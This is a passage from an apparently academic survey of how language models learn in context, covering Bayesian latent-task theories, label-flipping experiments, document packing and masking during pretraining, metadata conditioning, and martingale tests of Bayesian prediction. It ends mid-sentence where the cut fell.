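Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the prompt and then relying on what pretraining taught the model about it. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. A model that only recognises tasks would give the same answer if it saw the inputs and the labels as two separate lists, without knowing which label belonged to which input:

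$$p(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{(x_i,y_i)\})=p(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{x_i\},\{y_i\}).$$

A few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis. If the labels are "foo" and "bar" instead, the model needs the pairs of reviews and labels, because nothing else indicates which label goes with praise.

Bayesian inference can either choose a known task or learn a new one, depending on the prior. In the earlier coin example, a predictor whose prior covers only a few biases settles on the closest one, while a predictor with a uniform prior can learn any bias. Latent inference can therefore explain task learning, as long as the prior is broad enough to include the new task. Pan and colleagues similarly concede that "learning" a mapping might be an advanced form of recognition. It is harder to explain why a trained network would use a prior broader than the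 range of tasks in its training data.

### Theories with other assumptions

The hidden Markov model is probably the least realistic part of Xie and colleagues' setup. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) drop it in *Large Language Models Are Implicitly Topic Models*. They assume only that each task has its own value of a continuous latent variable, and that the examples affect the answer only through the information they give about that variable. Under these assumptions, the best examples are the ones that make the right task most probable.

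To find such examples, they added ten new "concept tokens" per task to the vocabulary of GPT-2-large and trained only those tokens' embeddings, so that the tokens acted as a description of the task. They then scored 100 labelled candidates by how probable the concept tokens were after each one, and kept the top four. The same four examples worked for other models. Averaged across eight GPT models and eight datasets, accuracy was 12.5% higher in relative terms than with randomly chosen examples. Replacing the trained concept tokens with random tokens removed the gain.

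The control makes it likely that the concept tokens contain information about the task. It is weaker evidence that the models infer a latent variable, because clear and typical examples would help almost any learner. The method also needs labelled data for each task, so it does not test what a model does with an unfamiliar task.

Xie and colleagues' main theorem applies in the limit of many examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that a finite number can be enough. Their guarantee covers the latent tasks in the pretraining mixture, so it is still about recognizing a known task. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) lets each answer depend on earlier examples as well as on the task, and averages the predictions over tasks, weighted by each task's posterior probability. The error of this average falls as 1/*T* after *T*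 examples. This fits the earlier bound on the total extra loss from not knowing the source. That total is limited however long the text is, so the average per example shrinks as examples accumulate.

In 2023, Michael Hahn and Navin Goyal proposed a more direct way to get new tasks, by combining simpler operations that occur in ordinary text. Thirty operations would give 900 ordered pairs. If the prior draws the two operations separately, it gives some probability to every pair, including "name the country's capital, then spell it backwards", even if training contained only 600 of them. But a prior that lists only those 600 pairs would fit the training data slightly better, so the training loss alone doesn't favour the broader one.

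### Kernel regression as a mechanism

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, object that the Bayesian theories don't explain how a transformer could carry out the inference. Exact inference in a hidden Markov model takes a chain of calculations that grows with the prompt, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They propose that the model instead takes a weighted vote among the examples' labels:

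$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,K(x_{\text{test}},x_i)}{\sum_i K(x_{\text{test}},x_i)}.$$

*K* measures how similar two inputs are. If one positive example has similarity 3 to the test input and two negative ones have similarity 1 each, the prediction is 60% positive. A single attention layer can compute this kind of weighted vote, because attention also takes an average of stored values weighted by similarity.

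This account conflicts with the Bayesian one only on mechanism. Under assumptions like those of Xie and colleagues, Han and colleagues prove that the Bayesian prediction approaches the weighted vote as examples accumulate, apart from an error. The size of that error depends on how far the task's text differs from the pretraining text. They also tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by using the attention weights of individual heads to average the labels of film-review examples. The averages from the best heads matched up to 89.2% of the model's answers. That is well above chance for two labels, but a match found by searching many heads doesn't establish that the model uses them this way.

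A weighted vote ignores the order of the examples, but real models are sensitive to it. Random labels should also ruin the vote, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why models often tolerate them.

### Random and reversed labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, had found this tolerance in six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. On up to 26 datasets, they gave each model 16 examples with either correct or random labels. Random labels lowered performance by at most about 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 on average for classification. Other changes usually had a larger effect. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 when the models predicted labels directly.

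These results fit task recognition well. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the inputs and the format are also evidence about the concept, so a prompt can indicate the task even if its labels are wrong.

Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment on 16 datasets and added a condition in which an arbitrary symbol, such as a number, consistently replaced each label. Accuracy rose steeply with model size and prompt length when the symbols were consistent, but stayed roughly flat when the labels were random. The largest models, given 32 examples, did better with meaningless but consistent labels than with meaningful but random ones. Small models therefore seemed to rely mostly on recognizing a known task, while large ones could also learn a new mapping.

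Reversed labels are a harder test, because the model has to go against what it knows. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used prompts that called positive reviews "negative" and vice versa, but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the prompt should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, but the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM fell to 31%, whereas its instruction-tuned versions did not fall below chance. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), further training on arbitrary label symbols restored the ability to follow reversed labels, although the training included no reversed labels.

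Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities the models gave to the labels, for every number of examples that fitted in the prompt. Random labels made LLaMA-2 70B's probabilities worse on all nine tasks. Kossen's team suggests that Min and colleagues missed much of this effect because they measured accuracy, used only 16 examples and tested mostly smaller models.

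A small calculation shows how accuracy can hide the effect. Suppose the prompt has already identified sentiment analysis, and the remaining question is whether its labels are reliable, with 90% correct, or random. Among 16 random labels, 8 will typically be correct. This evidence favours "random" by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^{8}\approx 3{,}500.$$

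If the prior odds were 100 to 1 in favor of "reliable", the odds are now about 35 to 1 in favor of "random". The probability of the usual label for a new review drops from 0.90 to 0.51, but accuracy doesn't change because the usual label is still the more probable one.

The same kind of predictor should quickly learn reversed labels. If the reversed rule gives each label in the prompt probability 0.9 and the usual rule gives it 0.1, seven examples outweigh prior odds of a million to one. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned reversed labels to some extent, including small models that *Larger language models* had described as ignoring them. But their confidence levelled off below what they reached with normal labels, even with the longest prompts. Either the prior for a reversed rule is extremely small, or these models don't weigh evidence as an ideal predictor would. More recent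 small models have similar trouble. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), only about half their answers matched the reversed labels on two sets of film reviews, no better than guessing.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have been in the training data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. All but one model did better than guessing. The models may well have known about authorship identification in general, but they had to learn these two writing styles from the prompt. A prior over possible writing styles would allow that without already representing either person.

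Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse when the competition is stronger.

### When the list of training tasks gets long

Nobody can list the tasks in web text, so *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks that can be counted. Each task is a vector **w** of eight hidden numbers. An example pairs a random input **x** with the output **w**·**x** plus noise of variance σ², and a sequence contains up to 16 examples of one task. Raventós and colleagues drew *M* tasks from a normal distribution and trained a transformer only on those tasks.

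The predictor with the lowest training loss is a weighted average of the *M* training vectors. Its weight on each vector is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-\mathbf w^{(i)}\!\cdot\mathbf x_j)^2\right).$$

For tasks drawn afresh from the normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the vector as

$$\hat{\mathbf w}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf y,$$

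where the rows of *X* are the inputs so far and **y** lists their outputs. Suppose there is just one hidden number, and the training tasks had slopes of −1 and 2. Given many examples with a slope of 1, the weighted average becomes certain that the slope is 2, the nearer of the two. Ridge regression finds a slope close to 1.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the weighted average and failed on new tasks. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of longer training on the same tasks reversed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Longer training moved the transformer towards the weighted average below that range and towards ridge regression above it, even though the weighted average would have given a lower training loss. With that many training tasks, the transformer solved new tasks almost optimally.

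Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network did well on new tasks only because it couldn't store so many training vectors precisely. They blurred each vector by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better than the blurred predictor. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while adding layers to a small network raised it. The paper's title uses "non-Bayesian" relative to a prior over the *M* training tasks. The network's predictions were still close to Bayesian for a prior over all possible tasks.

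### Two operating modes from one prior

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, show how one Bayesian predictor can first recognise a task and later learn a new one. They divide regression tasks into groups. The tasks in each group are scattered around a centre, and each group has its own typical inputs. Examples update the posterior by changing the probability of each group and shifting the estimate within it.

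Suppose there are two equally likely groups of slopes, centred on +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The true slope is 0.4, the noise has variance 1, and the inputs have an average square of 1. If the noise happens to cancel out, five examples give odds of about 28 to 1 for the positive group. Within that group, the prior has precision 1/0.04 = 25 and the examples have precision 5, so the estimated slope is

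$$\frac{25\times1+5\times0.4}{25+5}=0.90.$$

The predictor has identified the group but has learned little about this task. After 100 examples the estimate is 0.52, much closer to the true value.

This can explain why a few examples sometimes make predictions worse, as in one version of Xie and colleagues' synthetic corpus. The first few may lead the predictor to the wrong group, and only later examples correct the estimate. Lin and Lee also predicted that examples with random labels would help only up to a point. A few examples can identify the right group whatever their labels, but with many examples the predictor starts to fit the random labels. They observed performance decline as examples were added in Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4.

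Their theory describes an ideal predictor whose prior already contains the new slopes. It doesn't explain why a network trained on a finite list of tasks would behave as if it had such a prior.

### Predicting which strategy a network adopts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Their memorizing predictor has a prior over only the tasks in training, and their generalizing predictor has a prior over the whole distribution those tasks came from. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task. They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two, where the log odds on memorizing after *N* training steps with *D* tasks are

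$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Δ*L* is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss. The last term is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalizes. As training continues, the advantage in loss can overtake it, and the network then loses its ability to solve new tasks. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

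$$N^*=\left[\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make the switch take four times as long. With very many tasks, the two predictors become almost identical, Δ*L* approaches zero, and the switch might never happen.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on linear regression, a classification task and a task of predicting balls drawn from urns. They fitted α, β and γ to some of the trained networks' outputs and predicted the rest. For regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the outputs on average. With only three fitted numbers, the formula has little freedom to overfit. But the tests used sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors describe nearly everything the network does, and natural language probably allows many more predictors.

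The theory also conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' account of what happens above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks in the urn task drifted slowly towards memorizing even when there were many tasks, so the threshold may partly reflect how long the networks trained. They also found that wider networks memorized more, which is consistent with a smaller penalty for complexity.

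### A model trained only on synthetic languages

One way to prevent a model from memorizing tasks is never to repeat one. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences, each in a new "language". Each language is a random network of 8 to 32 hidden quantities that influence one another from step to step. At every step, the generating program converts eight of them into a byte. Some quantities change only every few steps, which creates the long-range dependence also found in natural text.

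The training data contained no real text, so the model can't recognise English from training. Yet its predictions improved steadily as it processed Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, with no change to its weights. The loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the loss from uniform guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes. Part of the difference between languages comes from their scripts, because an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

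The same model compressed source code, speech, piano music, proteins, DNA and molecular formulas better than the standard compressors gzip and PPMd. Its output was about 15% smaller than the best baseline's for code and speech, but under 3% smaller for DNA. It also learned to continue a count and, less reliably, to identify the larger of two numbers. It predicted the binary digits of π no better than chance, even after a million digits.

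This is strong evidence that a network can learn a new source from context if its training covers a broad enough family of sources. It is less clear that the network computes the Bayesian posterior over synthetic languages, because the paper doesn't compare it with the exact calculation. The network trained on no real text, but Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the training settings by how well it transferred to natural language.

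The transfer to language is still limited. A model can lower its bits per byte a lot by learning spelling and common phrases, without tracking what an article is about. The comparison with compressors leaves out Wikipedia, and even after a million bytes (about 200,000 English words), the model predicts Wikipedia worse than modern language models do.

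## Document boundaries and the assumption that one source wrote the context

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich generated each training sequence from a single artificial language, and most of the theories so far also assume that each document has one source. For a model to learn to infer a document-level latent, one source must have produced the whole context, the context must be long enough to reveal that source, and the training documents must come from varied sources. If all the training documents share one source, the model has nothing to infer, as Xie and colleagues found when they trained on a single concept.

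Web text is varied, but it often fails the other two requirements. In the two-author example, it took about 360 words to reach odds of 100 to 1, and many web pages are shorter. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, have more than 2,000 tokens.

### Four documents with several sources

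A forum thread has one topic but many authors. A username usually marks each change of author, and the same people come back later. When a user returns, a good predictor should therefore use what that user's earlier posts revealed, rather than start from scratch at every post.

A news story with quotations contains text from more than one source. The opening quotation mark signals a new speaker, and the closing mark signals a return to the journalist. A witness's slang is strong evidence about how the quotation will continue but weak evidence about the next unquoted sentence.

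In an anthology, each story has its own author, but all the stories reflect the editor's taste, so one ghost story makes another more likely. Titles mark the boundaries. A single story may also fill the model's whole context window, which then contains no change of author.

Text from a website's template, such as menus, cookie notices and links to other articles, is probably the hardest case because text extraction often removes the layout that separated it from the article. A cookie notice in the middle of a poem may help identify the website, but it is almost no evidence about the poet.

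We could still call a whole thread or web page a single source, because a source can be any process that generates text. The mixture equation would then hold, but each source would have to include rules for when the author changes and when an earlier author returns.

### Inferring a switch

Suppose a model gives source A a probability of 95% and source B 5%. Before each token, there is a 1% chance that the source is drawn afresh, with A and B equally likely. The probability that B produces the next token is

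$$0.99\times0.05+0.01\times0.5=0.0545,$$

or about 5.5%. If a visible boundary shows that a fresh draw has just happened, the probability should be 50%, because the earlier text is no longer relevant. Some boundaries are only partly informative. If the old source continues after nine boundaries in ten, and the tenth brings a fresh draw, B should get 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 9.5%.

Allowing for invisible switches between sources hardly changes the next prediction, but it lets a predictor adapt much faster after a switch. Suppose every token is twice as likely under the source that produced it as under the other one. After 1,000 tokens from A, a predictor that rules out switches needs 1,000 tokens from B to return to even odds. If the predictor instead assumes a 1% chance at each token that the source is redrawn at random from A and B, B's probability levels off at about 1% during the text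 from A, and seven tokens from B make it the likelier source. If the source never changes, allowing for switches increases the prediction loss by at most about 0.007 bits per token.

Genewein and colleagues tested whether networks can learn this kind of inference. Their training sequences had 256 binary digits, divided into segments that each came from a coin with its own bias. Nothing marked the switches between coins. In one version, a sequence had a switch at its midpoint with probability 1/2, each half had a switch at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on. An efficient algorithm can do exact inference for this process by averaging over all possible segmentations and over the coin's bias within each segment.

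The best training runs of transformers and LSTMs came close to the exact algorithm's loss, and a simpler recurrent network did slightly worse. When switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and matched a predictor that was given the location of each switch. Performance fell on sequences longer than those in training, which went up to 4,096 digits.

Unlike Xie and colleagues' theorem, this account doesn't need delimiters. Genewein and colleagues suggest that it could also help explain prompt injection, where text planted in a model's context changes its behaviour. But their segments consisted of coin tosses, which are far simpler than natural text.

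### Sequence packing and attention masks

Ordinary pretraining also introduces switches between sources. A model trains on windows of a fixed length, often thousands of tokens, and filling the space after each short document with blank tokens would waste computation. So developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into windows, a method called sequence packing. A special end-of-document token marks each join.

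Under the standard causal mask, a token can attend to everything earlier in the window, including unrelated documents. An intra-document mask blocks attention to other documents, so each document starts with an empty context.

If developers pack documents at random, the earlier documents contain no information about the next one. An ideal predictor would return to its prior at each end-of-document token, so masking attention to earlier documents would not affect its loss. If masking improves a real network, the network has probably not fully learned to ignore the earlier documents.

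In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, using windows of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. Three models used the causal mask and differed in whether documents packed together were chosen at random, from the same corpus (such as Wikipedia or GitHub), or for their similar content. A fourth used the intra-document mask. The table gives results for the shorter window, then the longer one.

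| Training setup | Perplexity | In-context learning accuracy | Closed-book questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random packing | 9.17 / 9.07 | 63.5% / 62.4% | 10.3% / 8.0% |
| Same corpus | 8.83 / 8.85 | 65.0% / 66.0% | 11.1% / 7.9% |
| Similar documents | 8.55 / 8.29 | 70.9% / 69.5% | 11.3% / 8.2% |
| Intra-document mask | 8.41 / 8.08 | 70.5% / 71.2% | 11.6% / 11.0% |

The intra-document mask gave the lowest perplexity in both cases. The improvement was especially large for GitHub code, where perplexity with the longer window fell from 7.50 under random packing to 5.01 under the mask. Part of the advantage may come from the test, which presented each document separately, as the masked model's training always did. In the other models' training, documents usually followed unrelated text.

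Zhao and colleagues also measured attention directly. They placed a 256-token document before an unrelated one, with an end-of-document token between them. Even at the 256th token of the second document, the causally masked models gave 45% to 52% of their attention to the first. The models clearly had not learned to treat the boundary as a complete break, though the irrelevant text may have affected their predictions less than these percentages suggest, because attention can fall on tokens that contribute little to the output.

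### From GPT-3 to later practice

OpenAI packed documents for GPT-3 without an intra-document mask. Zhao and colleagues say that OpenAI did this for efficiency and that most open-source training software followed. Their own masked training ran 4% slower.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues found the opposite. Blocking attention between documents made training 25% faster for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and raised its average score on ten benchmarks from 55.0 to 55.7. They cite the 2024 report on Meta's Llama 3 as a precedent for this masking. A mask leaves fewer token pairs to compare, but whether that saves time depends on how well the software skips the masked pairs. The efficiency argument for GPT-3's approach is much weaker than it was in 2020.

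### Packing related documents

Another option is to make the earlier documents useful. Shi and colleagues used a retrieval model to find each document's nearest neighbours by content, then ordered the collection along a path that visits each document once and tends to put neighbours next to each other. A full reset at each boundary is then no longer needed, because a document about the World Cup makes it more likely that the next one is also about football.

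They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens. The new method raised average accuracy on seven in-context classification tasks from 66.0% with random packing to 71.3%, and the average reading comprehension score from 37.6 to 43.2. Models trained this way also relied more on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The method gave no benefit on factual questions asked without a passage, where accuracy stayed at 17.0% on one set and fell from 49.3% to 48.0% on another.

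This pattern suggests that packing related documents together teaches a model to use its context rather than teaching it more facts. But Shi and colleagues compared this method only with others that allow attention between documents. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, masking attention between documents gave about the same in-context accuracy as packing similar documents when the context window was shorter, and higher accuracy when it was longer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing the distraction of unrelated documents.

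HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several documents, is an exception. With the longer window, the model trained on similar documents answered 14.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the masked model. A model may learn to connect documents better when its training windows contain related ones.

### Documents cut in two

Packing also splits documents that run past the end of a window. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with windows of eight tokens and documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Joining them in that order and cutting every eight tokens splits three of the five. The paper's alternative splits only the 14-token document, into pieces of 8 and 6, and then packs the windows as 8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3. Both methods use four windows. On real collections, the alternative needed less than 0.01%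 more windows.

Cutting a document can remove information that would explain the rest of the text. In a simple process that Ding and colleagues analyse, the first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later token repeats it with probability *p*. A model trained on complete sequences can treat the first token as the one the others copy. If training always cuts off the first token, that token becomes a latent variable that the model can infer only from its noisy copies.

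Suppose *p* is 0.9 and both models see the first token of a complete sequence. The model trained on complete sequences correctly assigns a repeat probability 0.9. The model trained on cut sequences treats the token as a noisy copy, so it assigns a repeat probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its expected loss is 0.505 bits, compared with 0.469 bits for the first model. The difference disappears as more tokens arrive, but more slowly if *p* is lower, because each copy reveals less.

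Splitting a code file across training windows may separate a variable's definition from its use. A model trained on such fragments can learn that names often appear without a definition, which is true of the fragments but can cause errors when the model writes programs. Ding and colleagues trained code models with 7 billion parameters and checked whether their programs used undefined names. Packing files into windows with fewer cuts reduced the share of programs with this error from 5.1% to 2.4% on one benchmark and from 9.5% to 4.0% on another.

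For language models with 13 billion parameters trained with 2,048-token windows, average reading comprehension rose from 46.7% to 48.9%. On questions where the passage contradicted common knowledge, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 51.0%. Scores on general knowledge tests changed little, probably because common facts appear in many documents and a model can learn them from uncut copies.

### Naming the source

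Developers can also label documents with their source. Gao and colleagues put each document's website domain before its text for the first 90% of training (metadata conditioning), then removed it for the last 10% (the "cooldown"). In the terms of the mixture equation, the model first learns to predict text from a known source, *p(next | past, D)*, and then to predict without the label. The loss covered only the document's own tokens, so the model was not directly trained to predict the domain name.

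The 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 across the ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training on the same 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Each result comes from a single run. Three runs of the ordinary model varied by about 0.1 points, but they shared the first 90% of their training, so separate runs might vary more. Perplexity on ordinary text did not improve (13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training).

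Replacing every domain name with a random string gave the same score of 56.7, so a label can be meaningless as long as it shows which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6. Domain endings such as "org", which group far too many documents together, gave 56.2. The cooldown was essential, because a model trained with domain names throughout scored only 50.3 when tested without them.

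Labels can also steer a model after training. On common-sense questions without worked examples, accuracy was 54.7% with no label, 60.9% after a trivia website's domain name, and 53.6% after 4chan's, a forum known for offensive posts. The domain name gives the model strong evidence about the source, which it would otherwise have to infer from the text.

### When a label makes inference worse

If training text is labeled with its source, a model may get less practice at inferring the source from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels of rules, with two possible rule sets per level, giving 32 grammars. Half of the training sequences began with labels for the rule sets at the first one, three or five levels. The others began with blank tokens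 instead.

Without labels at test time, all the models had almost the same loss. Their ability to continue a prompt grammatically was very different:

| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Probe results were similar. After five tokens, probes could recover the grammar from the activations of the model trained without labels, but did no better than chance for the models trained with three or five labels. Most of this gap had closed after 50 to 100 tokens.

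Higuchi and colleagues explain the results with the mixture equation, where the label takes the place of *D*. Labels make it easier to learn the predictions for each grammar, but they make the model worse at estimating the posterior over grammars. Errors in that estimate matter when a short prompt leaves the grammar uncertain, but once the prompt is long enough to make the grammar obvious, the model can benefit from its better predictions. This could explain why Gao and colleagues saw gains on benchmarks that supply five worked examples, although their cooldown also gave the model practice without labels.

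The scores of 81% and 0% are still strange for models with nearly equal losses, even when measured position by position. The way the models generated text may partly explain the gap. With one-token prompts, one group of models scored 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is exactly what five runs would give if one scored 100% and the other four scored 0%. This suggests that the models always output the most probable token. If so, a tiny change in probabilities can change the whole continuation, as in Reizinger and colleagues' argument about prompts. The benefit for long prompts is also modest, and the model trained with all five labels shows none at 50 tokens.

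### Burstiness

Labels and masks change how a model processes its documents, but the text itself also affects whether in-context learning develops. Words, names and topics tend to be bursty: they occur in clusters instead of evenly across a collection. For example, a rare surname may be absent from a million pages and then appear 20 times in one. Kuhn's cache exploited this property, which arises naturally when documents have different sources.

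In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied burstiness directly. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. In bursty sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times, and so had another class, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels in its weights or read them from the context.

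The test used two unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels, so the model could label them correctly only by using the context. Training on a larger share of bursty sequences improved performance on this test but weakened the model's memory for the labels of familiar characters. Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, because each class then appeared less often and was harder to memorise. Giving a class several possible labels, with only one used in any sequence, also strengthened in-context learning. The label is then a latent variable that the model has to infer for each sequence.

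Large language models both remember facts and learn from examples in their context. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, a transformer did both well only when a few classes were very common and most were rare. The best balance came when a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly true of words in natural languages. Memorising the common classes improved the model's predictions, and the context still helped it with the many rare ones.

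Recurrent networks never learned from the context in this setup, even when they had as many parameters as the transformers. That result doesn't generalise to all kinds of in-context learning, since LSTMs did better than transformers on Xie and colleagues' synthetic corpus.

Factors other than burstiness also matter in real text. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, packing similar documents made training windows burstier and improved in-context learning. But the intra-document mask raised accuracy to 70.5%, from 65.0% with same-corpus packing, although the windows were equally bursty by the paper's measure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that burstier windows help partly because they contain fewer distractions.

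### Parallel structures

Ordinary prose rarely contains lists of inputs and outputs, but it often repeats a pattern. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a parallel structure as two phrases in the same context window that follow the same distribution, as if they were two examples of one task. For example, a medical text contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013".

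To find these pairs, they took a trained model, updated its weights by one step on the earlier phrase, and checked whether the update helped it predict the end of the later phrase. If *c* is the beginning of the later phrase and *x* its last token, the strength of the pair is

$$\log p(x\mid c;\,w_{\text{after}})-\log p(x\mid c;\,w_{\text{before}}),$$

where *w* stands for the model's weights. If the update raises the probability of *x* from 0.10 to 0.15, for example, the strength is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. To save computation, the method updates the model on batches of earlier phrases instead of one at a time. The paired phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, so a model must often use distant text to benefit from them.

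Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text. In-context learning accuracy fell by 51% in relative terms, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The effect remained when they excluded simple repetitions of word sequences, so it involves more than copying.

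The intervention does more than remove the parallel structures. Putting a random token where a pattern should continue teaches the models that patterns are unreliable, and Chen and colleagues intended this to make them unlearn an ability they already had. The experiment therefore shows that in-context learning depends heavily on these patterns continuing to hold, but it is less direct evidence about how the ability first develops. A model trained from scratch on text without parallel structures might learn it another way.

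## Martingale tests of whether language models predict as Bayesians

Nobody can compute the correct posterior for web text, but researchers can test for consequences of Bayes' rule that hold for every prior. For example, if a model treats a list of tosses as coming from a single coin of unknown bias, its forecast should not drift as tosses it has generated are added to the list. Testing this requires only samples from the model.

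### Building a latent from forecasts

If being unsure of a coin's bias means being unsure of its unseen tosses, a forecaster who has seen four tosses can measure that uncertainty by simulating the rest. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, describe how:

1. Draw a fifth toss at random, using the current forecast.
2. Add it to the record, update the forecast, draw a sixth toss, and continue for a very long time.
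3. Note the proportion of heads in the completed record.
4. Return to the four real tosses and repeat.

Each run converges to its own proportion of heads, and the proportions from many runs form a distribution over the coin's bias. Fong and colleagues call this procedure predictive resampling and the distribution the martingale posterior.

With a uniform prior and three heads and one tail, the procedure is equivalent to running a Pólya urn that starts with four heads balls and two tails balls. The proportions of heads from many runs have a density proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*), which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, completing the data with a Bayesian model's forecasts gives the same distribution as drawing from the posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten noisy measurements of a quantity whose true value is 2.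 The exact posterior has a mean of 1.84 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and runs of 1,000 further simulated measurements reproduced it closely.

The method was designed for statisticians who would rather specify forecasts than a prior, and *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists extensions to time series and mixture models. It suits language models because they supply only forecasts. But it works only if the runs converge and their average matches the initial forecast. A condition called the martingale property guarantees both.

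### The martingale property

A predictor has the martingale property if, given any past, its forecast is the same for every future item:

$$P(X_{n+k}=x\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(X_{n+1}=x\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\quad\text{for every }k\ge 1.$$

Equivalently, if the predictor draws the next item from its own forecast and then updates on it, the new forecast equals the old one on average. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

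We can check the property by hand for the coin with a uniform prior. After three heads and one tail, the forecast for heads is 2/3. One more head would raise it to 5/7, and one more tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac57+\tfrac13\times\tfrac47=\tfrac{14}{21}=\tfrac23.$$

The urn that draws each outcome in proportion to the square of its number of balls forecasts heads with probability 16/20, or 0.80, when it holds four heads balls and two tails balls. A head would raise this to 25/29 and a tail would lower it to 16/25, so the expected forecast after one imagined toss is about 0.82. The forecast for heads rises on average without any new evidence about a coin. Falck and colleagues, who introduced the martingale property as a test for language models, call such a change an "introspective hallucination".

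Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but some predictors have it without being exchangeable. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, give the example of an urn that adds a different number of balls at different draws. If the urn holds *a* heads balls and *b* tails balls, and the next draw will add *d* balls of the drawn kind, the average forecast afterwards is

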